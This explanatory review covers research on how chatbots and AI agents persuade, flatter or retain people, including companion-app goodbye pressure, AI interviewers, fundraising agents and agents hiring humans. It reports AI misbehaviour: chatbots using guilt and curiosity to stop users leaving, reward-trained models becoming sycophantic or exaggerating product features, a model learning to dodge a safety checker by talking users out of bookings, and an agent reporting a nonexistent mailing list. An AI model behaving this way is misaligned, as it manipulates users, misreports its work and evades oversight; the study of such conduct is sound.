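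The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. They found none in replies from the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish.

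De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

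| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" (grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

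Every form of pressure kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye. The most effective was the promise of one more thing, which works by making people curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Two of the other messages seem designed to cause guilt, but how guilty people said they felt did not explain why they stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent, and enjoyment explained none. These findings about feelings rely on people's own reports, so they are weaker evidence than the figures in the table, which come from random assignment.

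Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had replied to the pressure, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people replied politely, and some of them reassured the chatbot. A system that measured success by the number of messages would have counted all of these replies as successes.

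Real users may behave differently, because the experimenters told participants when to say goodbye and asked them to wait for the reply. Still, the experiment is a useful comparison with Meta's chatbot, which learned to end conversations early because it was rewarded for hearts and hearts came with goodbyes. A reward for time or messages would instead favour replies that keep people from leaving. Neither reward measures whether people have finished what they came to do.

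### Learned behaviour and designed behaviour

A company can design a behaviour by writing it into the chatbot's instructions, or training can produce it without anyone asking for it. Meta's chatbot learned its goodbyes, since the three versions differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. GPT-4o also learned its flattery, but OpenAI had chosen the reward and then launched the model despite its testers' doubts.

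De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companion apps' farewells came from training or from developers' instructions. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them, but not why the other apps have them. Some of the clinging on Character.ai may also come from personalities that users wrote, since users create its characters. To settle the question, researchers would need to see the instructions each chatbot receives and compare the same model before and after training on users' behaviour.

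*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged. Only about 0.05% of the discussion named training on human feedback as the main cause. Users can't see how OpenAI trains its models, so their opinions are poor evidence about the cause.

Whether a behaviour was instructed or learned matters most when a company wants to correct it. The company can delete an instruction in a minute, but a learned behaviour may return in another form unless the company changes the reward. The difference matters less for responsibility, because a company that discovers what its reward has produced and keeps the model anyway has chosen to accept that behaviour.

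### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to subtract something for each reply that a person regrets. If the penalty is *λ*, a message's score becomes

replies − *λ* × regretted replies

In the earlier example, the honest question scores 30 and the guilt message scores 40 − 15*λ*, so the honest question scores higher if *λ* is more than two-thirds. But the operator has to learn who regretted replying. If only a third of those people say so, the guilt message scores 40 − 5*λ*, and *λ* must be more than 2 for the honest question to score higher.

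The penalty would not apply to some tactics because people don't mind them enough to complain. The promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation longest, yet it made them no more inclined to quit the app or criticise it to others than an ordinary goodbye did. They did rate it as more manipulative when asked, so an operator would have to ask people about the tactic itself rather than rely on complaints and departures.

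A fixed list of allowed tactics prevents a system from discovering new ones. The 2019 picker could not have learned to use guilt, because guilt was not among its nine options. But a list doesn't ensure that the sentences are true, and the 2019 software could still claim to love visiting statues. If the most manipulative tactic on the list gets the most replies, a system will also learn to rely on it.

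A company can instead have a second model check what the first one writes. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but in the booking scenario the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, which the checker was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

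Williams and colleagues also note that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about them. An operator could apply this to requests for help by withholding personal profiles from any system that learns from replies. The system could then exploit only weaknesses that many people share. The operator would lose the benefit of tailoring, but in the exercise trial that benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

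Changing how the rewards combine might also help. In a weighted sum, enough predicted hearts can make up for a low helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness, but they left this for later work. Similarly, a system that asks people for help could count a person's reply only if the system's message was true and put no pressure on them.

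Delayed ratings address a different weakness, which is that people rate a reply before they know how things will turn out. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed ratings on shopping assistants. They trained one version of a small language model on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the buyer needed. A larger language model supplied both sets of ratings. Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other.

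| Training | Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Delayed ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants were equally popular at first, so a trial that stopped there would not have revealed the problem. The one trained on immediate ratings had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that a product had a feature it lacked. A buyer who rates the conversation immediately is rating expectations the assistant created. Once the buyer knows what the product is like, exaggeration no longer gets a good rating.

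For a request for help, the equivalent would be to ask people a day or a week later whether they were glad they had answered. This would help identify people who replied out of momentary guilt. It would be less effective at detecting false praise, because a buyer sees a television's resolution after switching it on, but a person who believed that a stranger loved their photograph may never find out otherwise. To address this, an operator could first tell a random sample of people how the system had composed its message, then ask how they felt about having answered, and use those ratings as the reward.

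## Whether it matters that people know a machine is asking

If a photographer learns that software wrote the compliment under a picture, the compliment may lose its effect. The same could happen to a claim of shared interest or a personal question. A sensible reason for asking seems less likely to lose its effect, because a true reason is just as sensible when a program gives it.

In recent experiments, telling people that a machine is asking has had quite different effects from telling them what it is trying to get them to do.

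### Flattery from a computer

In the best-known experiment on flattery by machines, participants knew they were dealing with a computer. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with one on a task. Miura and Nittono, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, describe the task as a game in which the player thought of an animal and the computer tried to identify it from yes-or-no answers. When it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question to help it next time. Some players then received praise they believed reflected the quality of their question. Others received the same kind of praise but knew it had no basis, and the rest received generic feedback.

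Players who knew the praise was baseless still felt better than those who got generic feedback, and they rated their own performance and the computer more highly. They responded much like the players who believed the praise was sincere. But each group had only about 14 people, so this similarity is weak evidence that sincerity makes no difference. The experiment also did not test whether people would do the computer a favour.

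*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports another experiment, which did measure how much people helped a computer. They gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and they worked longer and did better work. But the experiment tested reciprocation rather than praise.

Miura and Nittono tested whether a computer gets more help if it praises people. Students played the guessing game with a computer that mostly praised their questions, mostly criticised them or made no comment. The computer then asked how many more animals they would enter data for. Among the 50 students in the analysis, those it had praised offered 4.7 on average, those it had criticised 5.4, and the rest 3.6. The praised students offered about one more animal than those who got no comment, but the margin of error was about two either way. In a quiz experiment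 with 72 students, praise again had no clear effect on how much extra work they did. Some of the praised students found the compliments annoying or hard to believe, and the researchers suspect these students took the praise as sarcasm. These experiments are too small to rule out a useful effect, but they give no reason to assume that people will help a computer more if they like it.

### Are computers still social actors?

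Fogg and Nass's work is part of the research on "computers are social actors" (CASA). Its proponents held that people respond socially to computers automatically, and that experience with computers does not weaken this response. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating a 1994 experiment on politeness. People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when somebody else does. In both experiments, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on that machine or on an identical one in another room.

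In 1994, with about ten people in each group, people gave a computer an average rating of 5.6 when they answered on that computer and 4.5 when they answered on another. In the replication, with 132 people, the average was 5.7 on both. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed a difference as large as the original one. However, Heyselaar notes that people now often assume that computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both machines. Both averages are close to the polite group's in 1994, which fits this explanation, but it would also fit if people now give higher ratings in general.

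Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Earlier studies found this effect with a talking car navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. Few people can have been used to chatbots in 2003, so novelty doesn't explain everything. Age may matter too. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. In *One size fits all?*, people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

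Given these results, we can't safely assume that a tactic that works for a person will also work for a machine. But they don't show that flattery from a machine fails, because the replication tested politeness and used a desktop computer that never called itself "I". Current chatbots are far better at conversation. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed their conflicts with a chatbot knew it was an AI but still trusted it more when it endorsed them. In a companion experiment, 804 people read replies in either a human-like or a machine-like style, and endorsement had similar effects in both. Approval can therefore raise trust without any pretence that it comes from a person.

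A chatbot that both praises people and agrees with them may seem insincere. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 participants that varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral and whether it changed its position to agree with the user. Agreement raised trust in the neutral chatbot but lowered trust in the complimentary one.

### A chatbot called Jessie

The most detailed experiment on disclosure in requests began with conversations between people. *Persuasion for Good* paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly chose one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received tips and example sentences. In the 1,017 conversations, 54% of those asked gave something. The paper identified ten persuasion strategies in a sample of 300 conversations, including emotional appeals, facts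 about the charity, personal stories and personal questions.

It is unclear how much the choice of strategy mattered. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label the strategies in all 1,017 conversations and found that the strategies predicted donations poorly. People gave less often when the persuader tried to make them feel guilty. Guilt may have put them off, or persuaders may have resorted to it with people who were already refusing.

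In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the same conversations to build a chatbot. One part classified what the user had just said, a second chose the next step from a fixed plan, and a third found a suitable sentence. For its appeals, the chatbot reused sentences the human persuaders had written. It could therefore promise to donate, or say that it and its brother had once replaced birthday gifts with donations. Such claims were false coming from a chatbot, whatever name it used.

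The researchers randomly assigned 790 Mechanical Turk workers to chat with "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The label appeared in front of every message, so each person saw it at least ten times. They also randomly varied how the conversation opened:

- with no questions, so that the chatbot asked for a donation straight away;
- with impersonal questions, such as whether the person had heard of Save the Children;
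- with personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?";
- with both kinds of question.

Participants earned $2 and could give away any part of it. They entered the amount privately after the chat, so they could break a promise made to Jessie. Overall, 45% gave something. No opening was reliably better than the others, though donation rates were highest when the request came without any questions first. This resembles the result on Twitter, where openly automated accounts did best with a plain request.

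The bot label did little to make people aware that they were talking to a machine. Among people who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% said afterwards that they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie". The share was slightly higher with the label, when it should have been lower, but the difference is well within the margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Some people who saw the label thought the replies were too heartfelt for a machine. Others who saw only "Jessie" suspected a bot because the answers came too fast or they kept being asked the same question.

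Shi and colleagues therefore also compared people by what they believed.

| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in each group? | Effect on giving |
|---|---|---|
| "Jessie (bot)" against "Jessie", everyone | Yes | No clear difference |
| Believed it was a human against believed it was a bot | No | Odds of giving 1.55 times as high |
| "Jessie (bot)" against "Jessie", only people who believed the label | No | Odds of giving 0.59 times as high |

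Compared with no questions, personal questions also seemed to work better among people who thought Jessie was human than among those who thought it was a bot. Among people who were asked personal questions, those who thought Jessie was human were more likely to give. One explanation is that a question about children seems friendly from another parent but intrusive from a program, which has no obvious reason to ask.

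### Why comparisons by belief prove less

The researchers randomly assigned the label but not the belief, so people who took Jessie for a human may have differed from the others in ways that also affect giving. These differences could distort the result. Suppose, for example, that 100 people see each label and the label affects nobody. In each group, 35 people are trusting and take Jessie for a human whatever the label, and 55% of them give. The other 65 take it for a bot, and 40% of them give. Overall, about 45% of each group gives.

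If we keep only the people who believed their label, the "Jessie" group consists of the 35 trusting people, 55% of whom give, and the "Jessie (bot)" group consists of the 65 others, 40% of whom give. The label appears to reduce giving by 15 percentage points, although it had no effect. The odds ratio in this example is 0.55, close to the 0.59 in the experiment, so differences between people could in principle account for the entire effect.

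The quality of each conversation could also have influenced both participants' beliefs about Jessie and their giving. A chatbot that misunderstands an answer and asks again reveals that it is a machine and makes a worse case for the charity. Participants also did not say who they thought Jessie was until after the conversation, and someone who had just decided to give money might prefer to think that a person had asked.

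People who saw the label "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely to give. Shi and colleagues think a machine posing as a person made them uncomfortable. This is plausible, but the test they report doesn't establish it. They tested whether the label's effect depended on whether people doubted it. People who doubted the label suspected a bot if it was "Jessie" and a human if it was "Jessie (bot)". If people simply gave more when they thought they were talking to a human, the test would give the same result, even if a disguised bot did no worse than a labelled one.

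Among people who believed their label, those who thought they were talking to a human were more likely to give a different amount from the one they had promised, though this comparison is not randomised either. The researchers suggest that people promise more to another person to avoid looking mean, and feel less of this pressure with a bot. If so, promises made to a chatbot that passes for human would overstate what people go on to donate.

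The experiment therefore shows that a small label can fail to inform people, but it leaves open what would happen if they all knew.

### Why disclosure may not have mattered on Instagram

The Instagram system that learned from replies introduced each question with "We are a computer science research project." Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the response rate changed when the system identified itself as an AI, and found no statistically detectable difference. They conclude that people were not answering merely because an AI was a novelty or because they wanted to support research. Their main text gives no response rates for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large an effect the test might have missed.

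Several differences could explain why disclosure seemed to matter less here than it did for Jessie. Naming a bird takes a few seconds, whereas Jessie asked people to give up money they had just earned. The researchers stated an honest purpose, and it is obvious why software learning to recognise birds would ask what kind of bird is in a picture. The exchange was also usually just one question and one answer. Jessie asked about people's lives and told stories about its own, so discovering that it was a machine changed the meaning of much of what it had said.

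It is also possible that disclosure had a similar effect in both experiments. The randomised comparison of Jessie's labels found no clear effect on giving, just as the Instagram test found none on replies. The contrast between the experiments comes from comparing people by what they believed, which is less reliable than comparing randomised groups.

The Instagram result doesn't show that compliments still work when people know a machine is asking either, because the 2022 system asked plain questions. When people learn that a program wrote "I love visiting statues!", they can discount the remark and still answer the question. To find out whether the remark still helps, researchers would need to compare requests with and without it, all openly sent by a machine.

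### Experiments with current language models

Many people now recognise a chatbot without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a language model that argued for a policy of the kind a campaign might promote. They told the model to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. They randomly varied what participants saw before and during the chat, then measured how much participants' support for the policy had changed on a 100-point scale.

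| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But in every group, including the one with no label, 98–99% of people said they had talked to an AI, so the label only gave people information they already had. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, many people didn't believe the label.

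Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect. People argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for the campaign. The notice quoted the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. People may object more to a persuader that has been told to hide its goal than to one that hasn't. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. On a real website, some would probably have left after reading the notice, so disclosure would have reduced the campaign's influence further.

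In other recent experiments, too, the word "AI" alone made little difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which conversation was about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. They also cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

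Disclosing a commercial purpose doesn't always help either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an online shopping experiment that explicitly warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". The researchers concluded that such notices appear insufficient. They suspect that people noticed which products were sponsored but didn't connect this with the chatbot's arguments. A notice may need to explain how the program will try to influence people, as the one in the British experiment did.

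Language models have also become far better at asking for money than Jessie was. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people received a £1 bonus and talked about Save the Children with either a language model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human or ask what they believed, so the study did not test the effect of disclosure.

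A related experiment in the same paper suggests that the advantage did not come from seeming human. When the researchers made the models write short messages at human speed, people rated them 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. Yet these models changed opinions on policy by 4.2 points less than models without the limits. They also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, which probably explains why they were less persuasive.

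Most of these experiments concern opinions, and disclosing that a machine is speaking may weaken compliments more than it weakens arguments. A fact about a policy is equally relevant whoever states it. But "I love photography too" matters only if the speaker has interests, and "What a great statue!" normally expresses somebody's pleasure in the picture. The flattery experiments suggest that such remarks can still please people who know a computer produced them, but we don't know whether they also make those people more willing to help.

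### Testing a tactic under disclosure

Disclosure can lower the response to every request, because some people don't want to help machines at all. One of the people the Twitter bots approached said so. An operator who only compares a compliment with and without disclosure therefore can't tell how much of the loss comes from dislike of machines and how much from the compliment itself. To separate the two, the operator also needs to send a plain question with and without disclosure.

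| Request | Machine not disclosed | Machine disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 20% | 15% |
| Question with a claim of shared interest | 35% | 16% |
| Question with a true reason | 35% | 30% |

The plain question did 5 points worse when people were told that a machine was asking. Without that disclosure, claiming a shared interest and giving the true reason each did 15 points better than the plain question. With it, the true reason still did 15 points better, but the shared interest did only 1 point better. The claim of shared interest therefore worked because people thought a person was making it. The true reason did 5 points worse with disclosure only because every request did.

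Such a test needs a large sample, because detecting a change in a tactic's gain takes about four times as many people as detecting an average gain of the same size. The operator should also survey some of the people approached to find out who they thought had sent the request. If a third of them still think it was a person, as in the 2020 experiment, the test has not measured the effect of knowing that a machine is asking. If nearly everyone already knew, as in 2026, a label will change little, and the operator should test a notice that also explains the purpose of the request and how the program chose its wording.

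Designers can use the result to decide which tactics to keep. If a tactic's gain disappears once people understand that a machine is asking, the gain depended on a false belief, and a designer who intends to be honest about the machine has no reason to keep the tactic. If the gain remains, it did not depend on that belief, but it could still depend on another false belief. For example, a program that admits to being a program can still give a false reason for its question, and people may believe that reason.

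## AI interviewers and agents that recruit people

Most of the requests described so far were for one answer or one small favour, but language models can now be used to request much more. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a program interview Claude's users about what they wanted and feared from AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on these interviews, which were held in 70 languages with people in 159 countries. Other programs, known as agents, work towards a goal for days or weeks with little supervision. Some have asked strangers for donations, invited them to an event or paid them to run errands.

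### How an AI interviewer keeps people talking

An ordinary survey records which option a person picked but not why. A human interviewer can find out by asking follow-up questions, but few projects can afford to interview thousands of people this way. An AI interviewer is a language model given a list of topics and instructions on how to behave. Researchers take most of these instructions from handbooks for human interviewers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) told their AI interviewer to stay neutral and to practise active listening, which includes acknowledging what someone has said. They also told it to ask follow-up questions that let people elaborate without steering them.

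Developers can divide this work among several components, as Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues did in *Can AI interview?* (2026). One component checks whether the person has already answered the next question, another rewords the question to fit what they have said, and a third writes follow-up questions. In a sample conversation, a person types that they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition, and the interviewer asks what event or experience at that age led to it. The question repeats a detail from the answer, much as the waiters in Dolinski's examples repeated their customers' words. A typing animation is meant to keep people engaged while they wait for the next question.

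Researchers usually tell people that the interviewer is a machine, so any rapport doesn't depend on hiding this. They also have less reason than the makers of companion apps to prolong the conversation, because they have a list of questions to finish. But an interview can still go on too long. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their instructions on the newly released GPT-5, it asked so many follow-up questions that they went back to GPT-4o.

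### AI and human interviewers

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or a human interviewer, and each student knew which kind they had. The students talked about times when they had needed help with their studies. Everyone typed. The two human interviewers, who had some training but were not experts, sat in the next room. The AI interviewer used a small language model that ran on the researchers' own equipment.

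| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

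The AI interviewer got 65% more text than the human interviewers in about the same time, mainly because it wrote its questions faster. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions, so the limit also affected how many questions the AI asked. Individual answers were shorter and slightly less specific than those the human interviewers got, but with so few students both differences could be due to chance. The data are compatible with human interviewers getting answers that are up to 0.7 points more specific on a five-point scale, which would be a meaningful difference.

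Only students interviewed by an AI skipped questions. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that its questions may have become repetitive. If the first explanation is right, researchers lose some answers because students feel freer to refuse, which is good for the students.

The experiment provides little evidence about how much rapport helps human interviewers, because the interviews were typed, with no voice or face, and the researchers left out the friendly introduction that interviewers normally give. They also discarded all four AI interviews from the first day because the software had malfunctioned, so the results apply only to the system when it works.

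In a much larger comparison, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants picked the AI when they could choose. However, applicants found the AI less natural, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Applicants also want the job and will answer questions from almost anyone who can help them get it, so people who gain nothing from an interview are a better test of whether an interviewer can keep them talking.

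### AI interviews and ordinary surveys

In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 Americans about immigration and tariffs. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the survey and paid everyone $3. In one version, people also typed an answer to a fixed question about why they held their position. In three others, they talked to an AI interviewer, which was instructed to ask at most three follow-up questions but sometimes asked more.

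| Version | Median time | Median pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions only | 7 minutes | $25.90 |
| Multiple choice, then a fixed "why?" | 9 minutes | $20.49 |
| Multiple choice, then AI interview | 12 minutes | $14.59 |
| AI interview only | 13 minutes | $13.90 |
| AI interview, then multiple choice | 14.5 minutes | $12.41 |

People wrote more than twice as much to the AI interviewer as they did in reply to the fixed question. They also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more for their views on tariffs. The AI interview made the survey longer, but satisfaction was only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale than without it, a difference that chance could explain. Only ten people didn't finish the survey, and all of them left before the part that could include an interview.

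It is less clear how much of the extra text came from tailoring the questions to each answer, because the AI also asked more questions than the fixed version did. A better test would compare tailored follow-up questions with the same number of standard ones. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues that compared an AI interviewer that tailored its follow-up questions with one that asked everyone the same ones. People were more satisfied with the tailored interview, but their answers were no richer on several measures. This suggests that people say more mainly because they are asked more questions, and that tailoring makes the questions more pleasant to answer. Geiecke and Jaravel's own interviews about meaning in life drew 142% more words than open text boxes did, but that comparison also can't separate the effect of tailoring from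 the effect of asking more questions.

An interviewer that only asks questions can also change what people think, or at least what they report. Austin and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions at the end of the survey. People who had answered them and then discussed their answers with the AI were more likely to change their answers than people who had discussed nothing, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. On average, the changes made answers slightly more extreme, by about 0.06 points for immigration and 0.05 for tariffs on a seven-point scale. The fixed "why?" question may have had a similar effect, so people could have changed their answers because they explained themselves rather than because they talked to a machine.

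Other studies found clearer signs that follow-up questions burden respondents. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, surveyed about 1,800 Americans using a chatbot that could ask one follow-up after each open question. On opinion questions, requests to elaborate produced more specific answers with more explanation. But the average conversation took six minutes instead of three, and 2 to 3% more people left after the first request. Later requests caused no further drop-out, perhaps because people got used to them or because those who disliked them had already left. People who stayed rated the survey slightly less easy, more frustrating and less satisfying.

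In another version of this survey, the chatbot guessed which category an answer belonged to and asked the person to confirm it. When people explained their view of the economy, they accepted 96% of its guesses, but independent coders agreed with only 67% of those they checked. For preferred news source, the figures were 93% and 61%. The gap suggests that people tend to say yes, which supports the earlier worry about questions like "Is it Rome?"

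Wuttke and colleagues interviewed people in Germany about migration, then gave them an ordinary survey on the same subject. People found the interview more engaging, and a large majority thought it captured their views better. Yet many said they would prefer the ordinary survey next time, especially if they had typed their answers. Those who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the interview. Typed answers also grew shorter after about ten exchanges. A high rating for one conversation therefore doesn't mean that people will agree to the next request.

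The ratings also leave out many of the people who liked the interview least. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to an interview but analysed only 571. They couldn't match the interview and survey records of about a quarter, and many others didn't finish, particularly those who had to speak. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that 86% of people who completed a phone survey with an AI had a neutral or positive experience, but this figure also excludes people who hung up.

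### Agents that ask the public for help

AI interviewers talk to people who have already agreed to take part, but an agent may have to find people first. The best-documented examples come from AI Village, a project by the nonprofit Sage that gives several language models computers, a shared chat and a goal, and lets the public watch. In April 2025 the goal was to raise as much money for charity as possible. Over 38 days, four agents raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium through Twitter campaigns and direct messages, according to a machine-written summary by AI Digest, Sage's website.

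For the next goal, the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They posted on Twitter and set up an RSVP form. One agent, OpenAI's o3, also reported a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. About 25 people came to the event in a San Francisco park, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Larissa Schiavo, who hosted it, writes that they were mostly people she knew. The turnout therefore reflects her social circle more than the agents' ability to attract strangers.

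In April 2026, a larger group of agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. In one appeal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself as an AI, said what the charity does, and described the campaign as an interesting experiment in cooperation between models. It offered true reasons and some novelty, without complimenting readers or claiming to share their interests. At one point the campaign had raised $205 from five people. AI Digest headlined an article on the agents' fundraising "More capable AI, less money raised".

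None of these campaigns compared one appeal with another, so they can't show which tactics worked. Donations may have fallen because the novelty wore off. The fall isn't evidence that honesty about being a machine puts donors off, because the 2025 agents were part of the same public project. Language models did much better in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the people in it had just received a bonus and had agreed to a conversation. The agents in AI Village first had to get strangers' attention, and few people gave it.

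### The thank-you emails

On Christmas Day 2025, the AI agents in AI Village had the goal "Do random acts of kindness". They pursued it by sending hundreds of unsolicited emails, many thanking well-known programmers for their work, according to an AI Village summary quoted by It's FOSS. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously in public. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained. The programmer Simon Willison, who traced the emails to AI Village, found that the agents had also written to The Carpentries, an educational nonprofit.

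The emails contained compliments like those in an augmented request, but no request, so recipients were not objecting to being asked for a favour. They had received thanks that no person had decided to send, from software whose operators had given it a goal and an email account. After the complaints, the agents began building a system for people to opt in to acts of kindness. Gizmodo reported that Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals.

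Three programmers among the hundreds of recipients were angry, but nobody surveyed the others, so we don't know how common that reaction was. Some may have been pleased, and most may never have read the message. The case does show that a compliment can do harm even when the sender asks for nothing.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

An agent with a budget can also pay for help. RentAHuman, an online marketplace launched in February 2026, lets agents post jobs for people and hold the payment until the work is done. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February for their paper *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The site recorded whether each job was posted through the ordinary web page or through a channel meant for software.

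The software channels accounted for 99 jobs, or 32.7%. People may have decided to post some of these, since a person can write a short program to post jobs. Some of the accounts did behave like software, including one that posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The figure could also understate the share posted by agents, because an agent can operate the web page as a person would.

The jobs ranged from taking photographs to calling a public institution to confirm its opening hours. Half offered $25 or less per worker, and more than a third offered under $10. Two researchers independently judged which jobs could be used for abuse, such as fraud, impersonation or social media manipulation, and they agreed closely. They list 35 abusive jobs by category but count 51 in their test of screening rules, so the share was between about 12% and 17%. Simple rules that searched for suspicious wording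 and prices caught all 51 and wrongly flagged only one other job. The sample covers the site's first two weeks, when it attracted much curiosity, and may not resemble later use.

Workers on the site could learn little about who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 jobs as coming from a "human", including every job from the software channels. Workers also saw only the immediate task, so a person confirming a library's opening hours, for example, couldn't tell whether the answer would help correct a map or plan a fraud.

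### Pay and rapport

Pay tends to get people to start a survey, as the trials reviewed by Edwards and colleagues showed, while rapport with a responsive interviewer tends to get more effort from people who have already started. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, everyone was paid $3, but people who had the AI interview first spent about twice as long as people who answered only multiple-choice questions. The researchers would have had to pay them about $6.25 to match the other group's hourly rate. The computing cost less than one cent per interview, so the longer conversation used little besides the respondents' time.

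These people may not have been worse off for it. Even the lowest median rate was above $12 an hour, which counts as good pay for an online survey, and many seem to have enjoyed the conversation. Of the 1,057 people who left comments after an AI interview, 470 praised it and 126 criticised it. But enjoyment is harder to judge in advance than pay. A worker can compare $10 with the length of an errand before accepting it, while someone in a pleasant conversation doesn't know how many more questions are coming. An interviewer can make this easier to judge by saying at the start how long the conversation will take.

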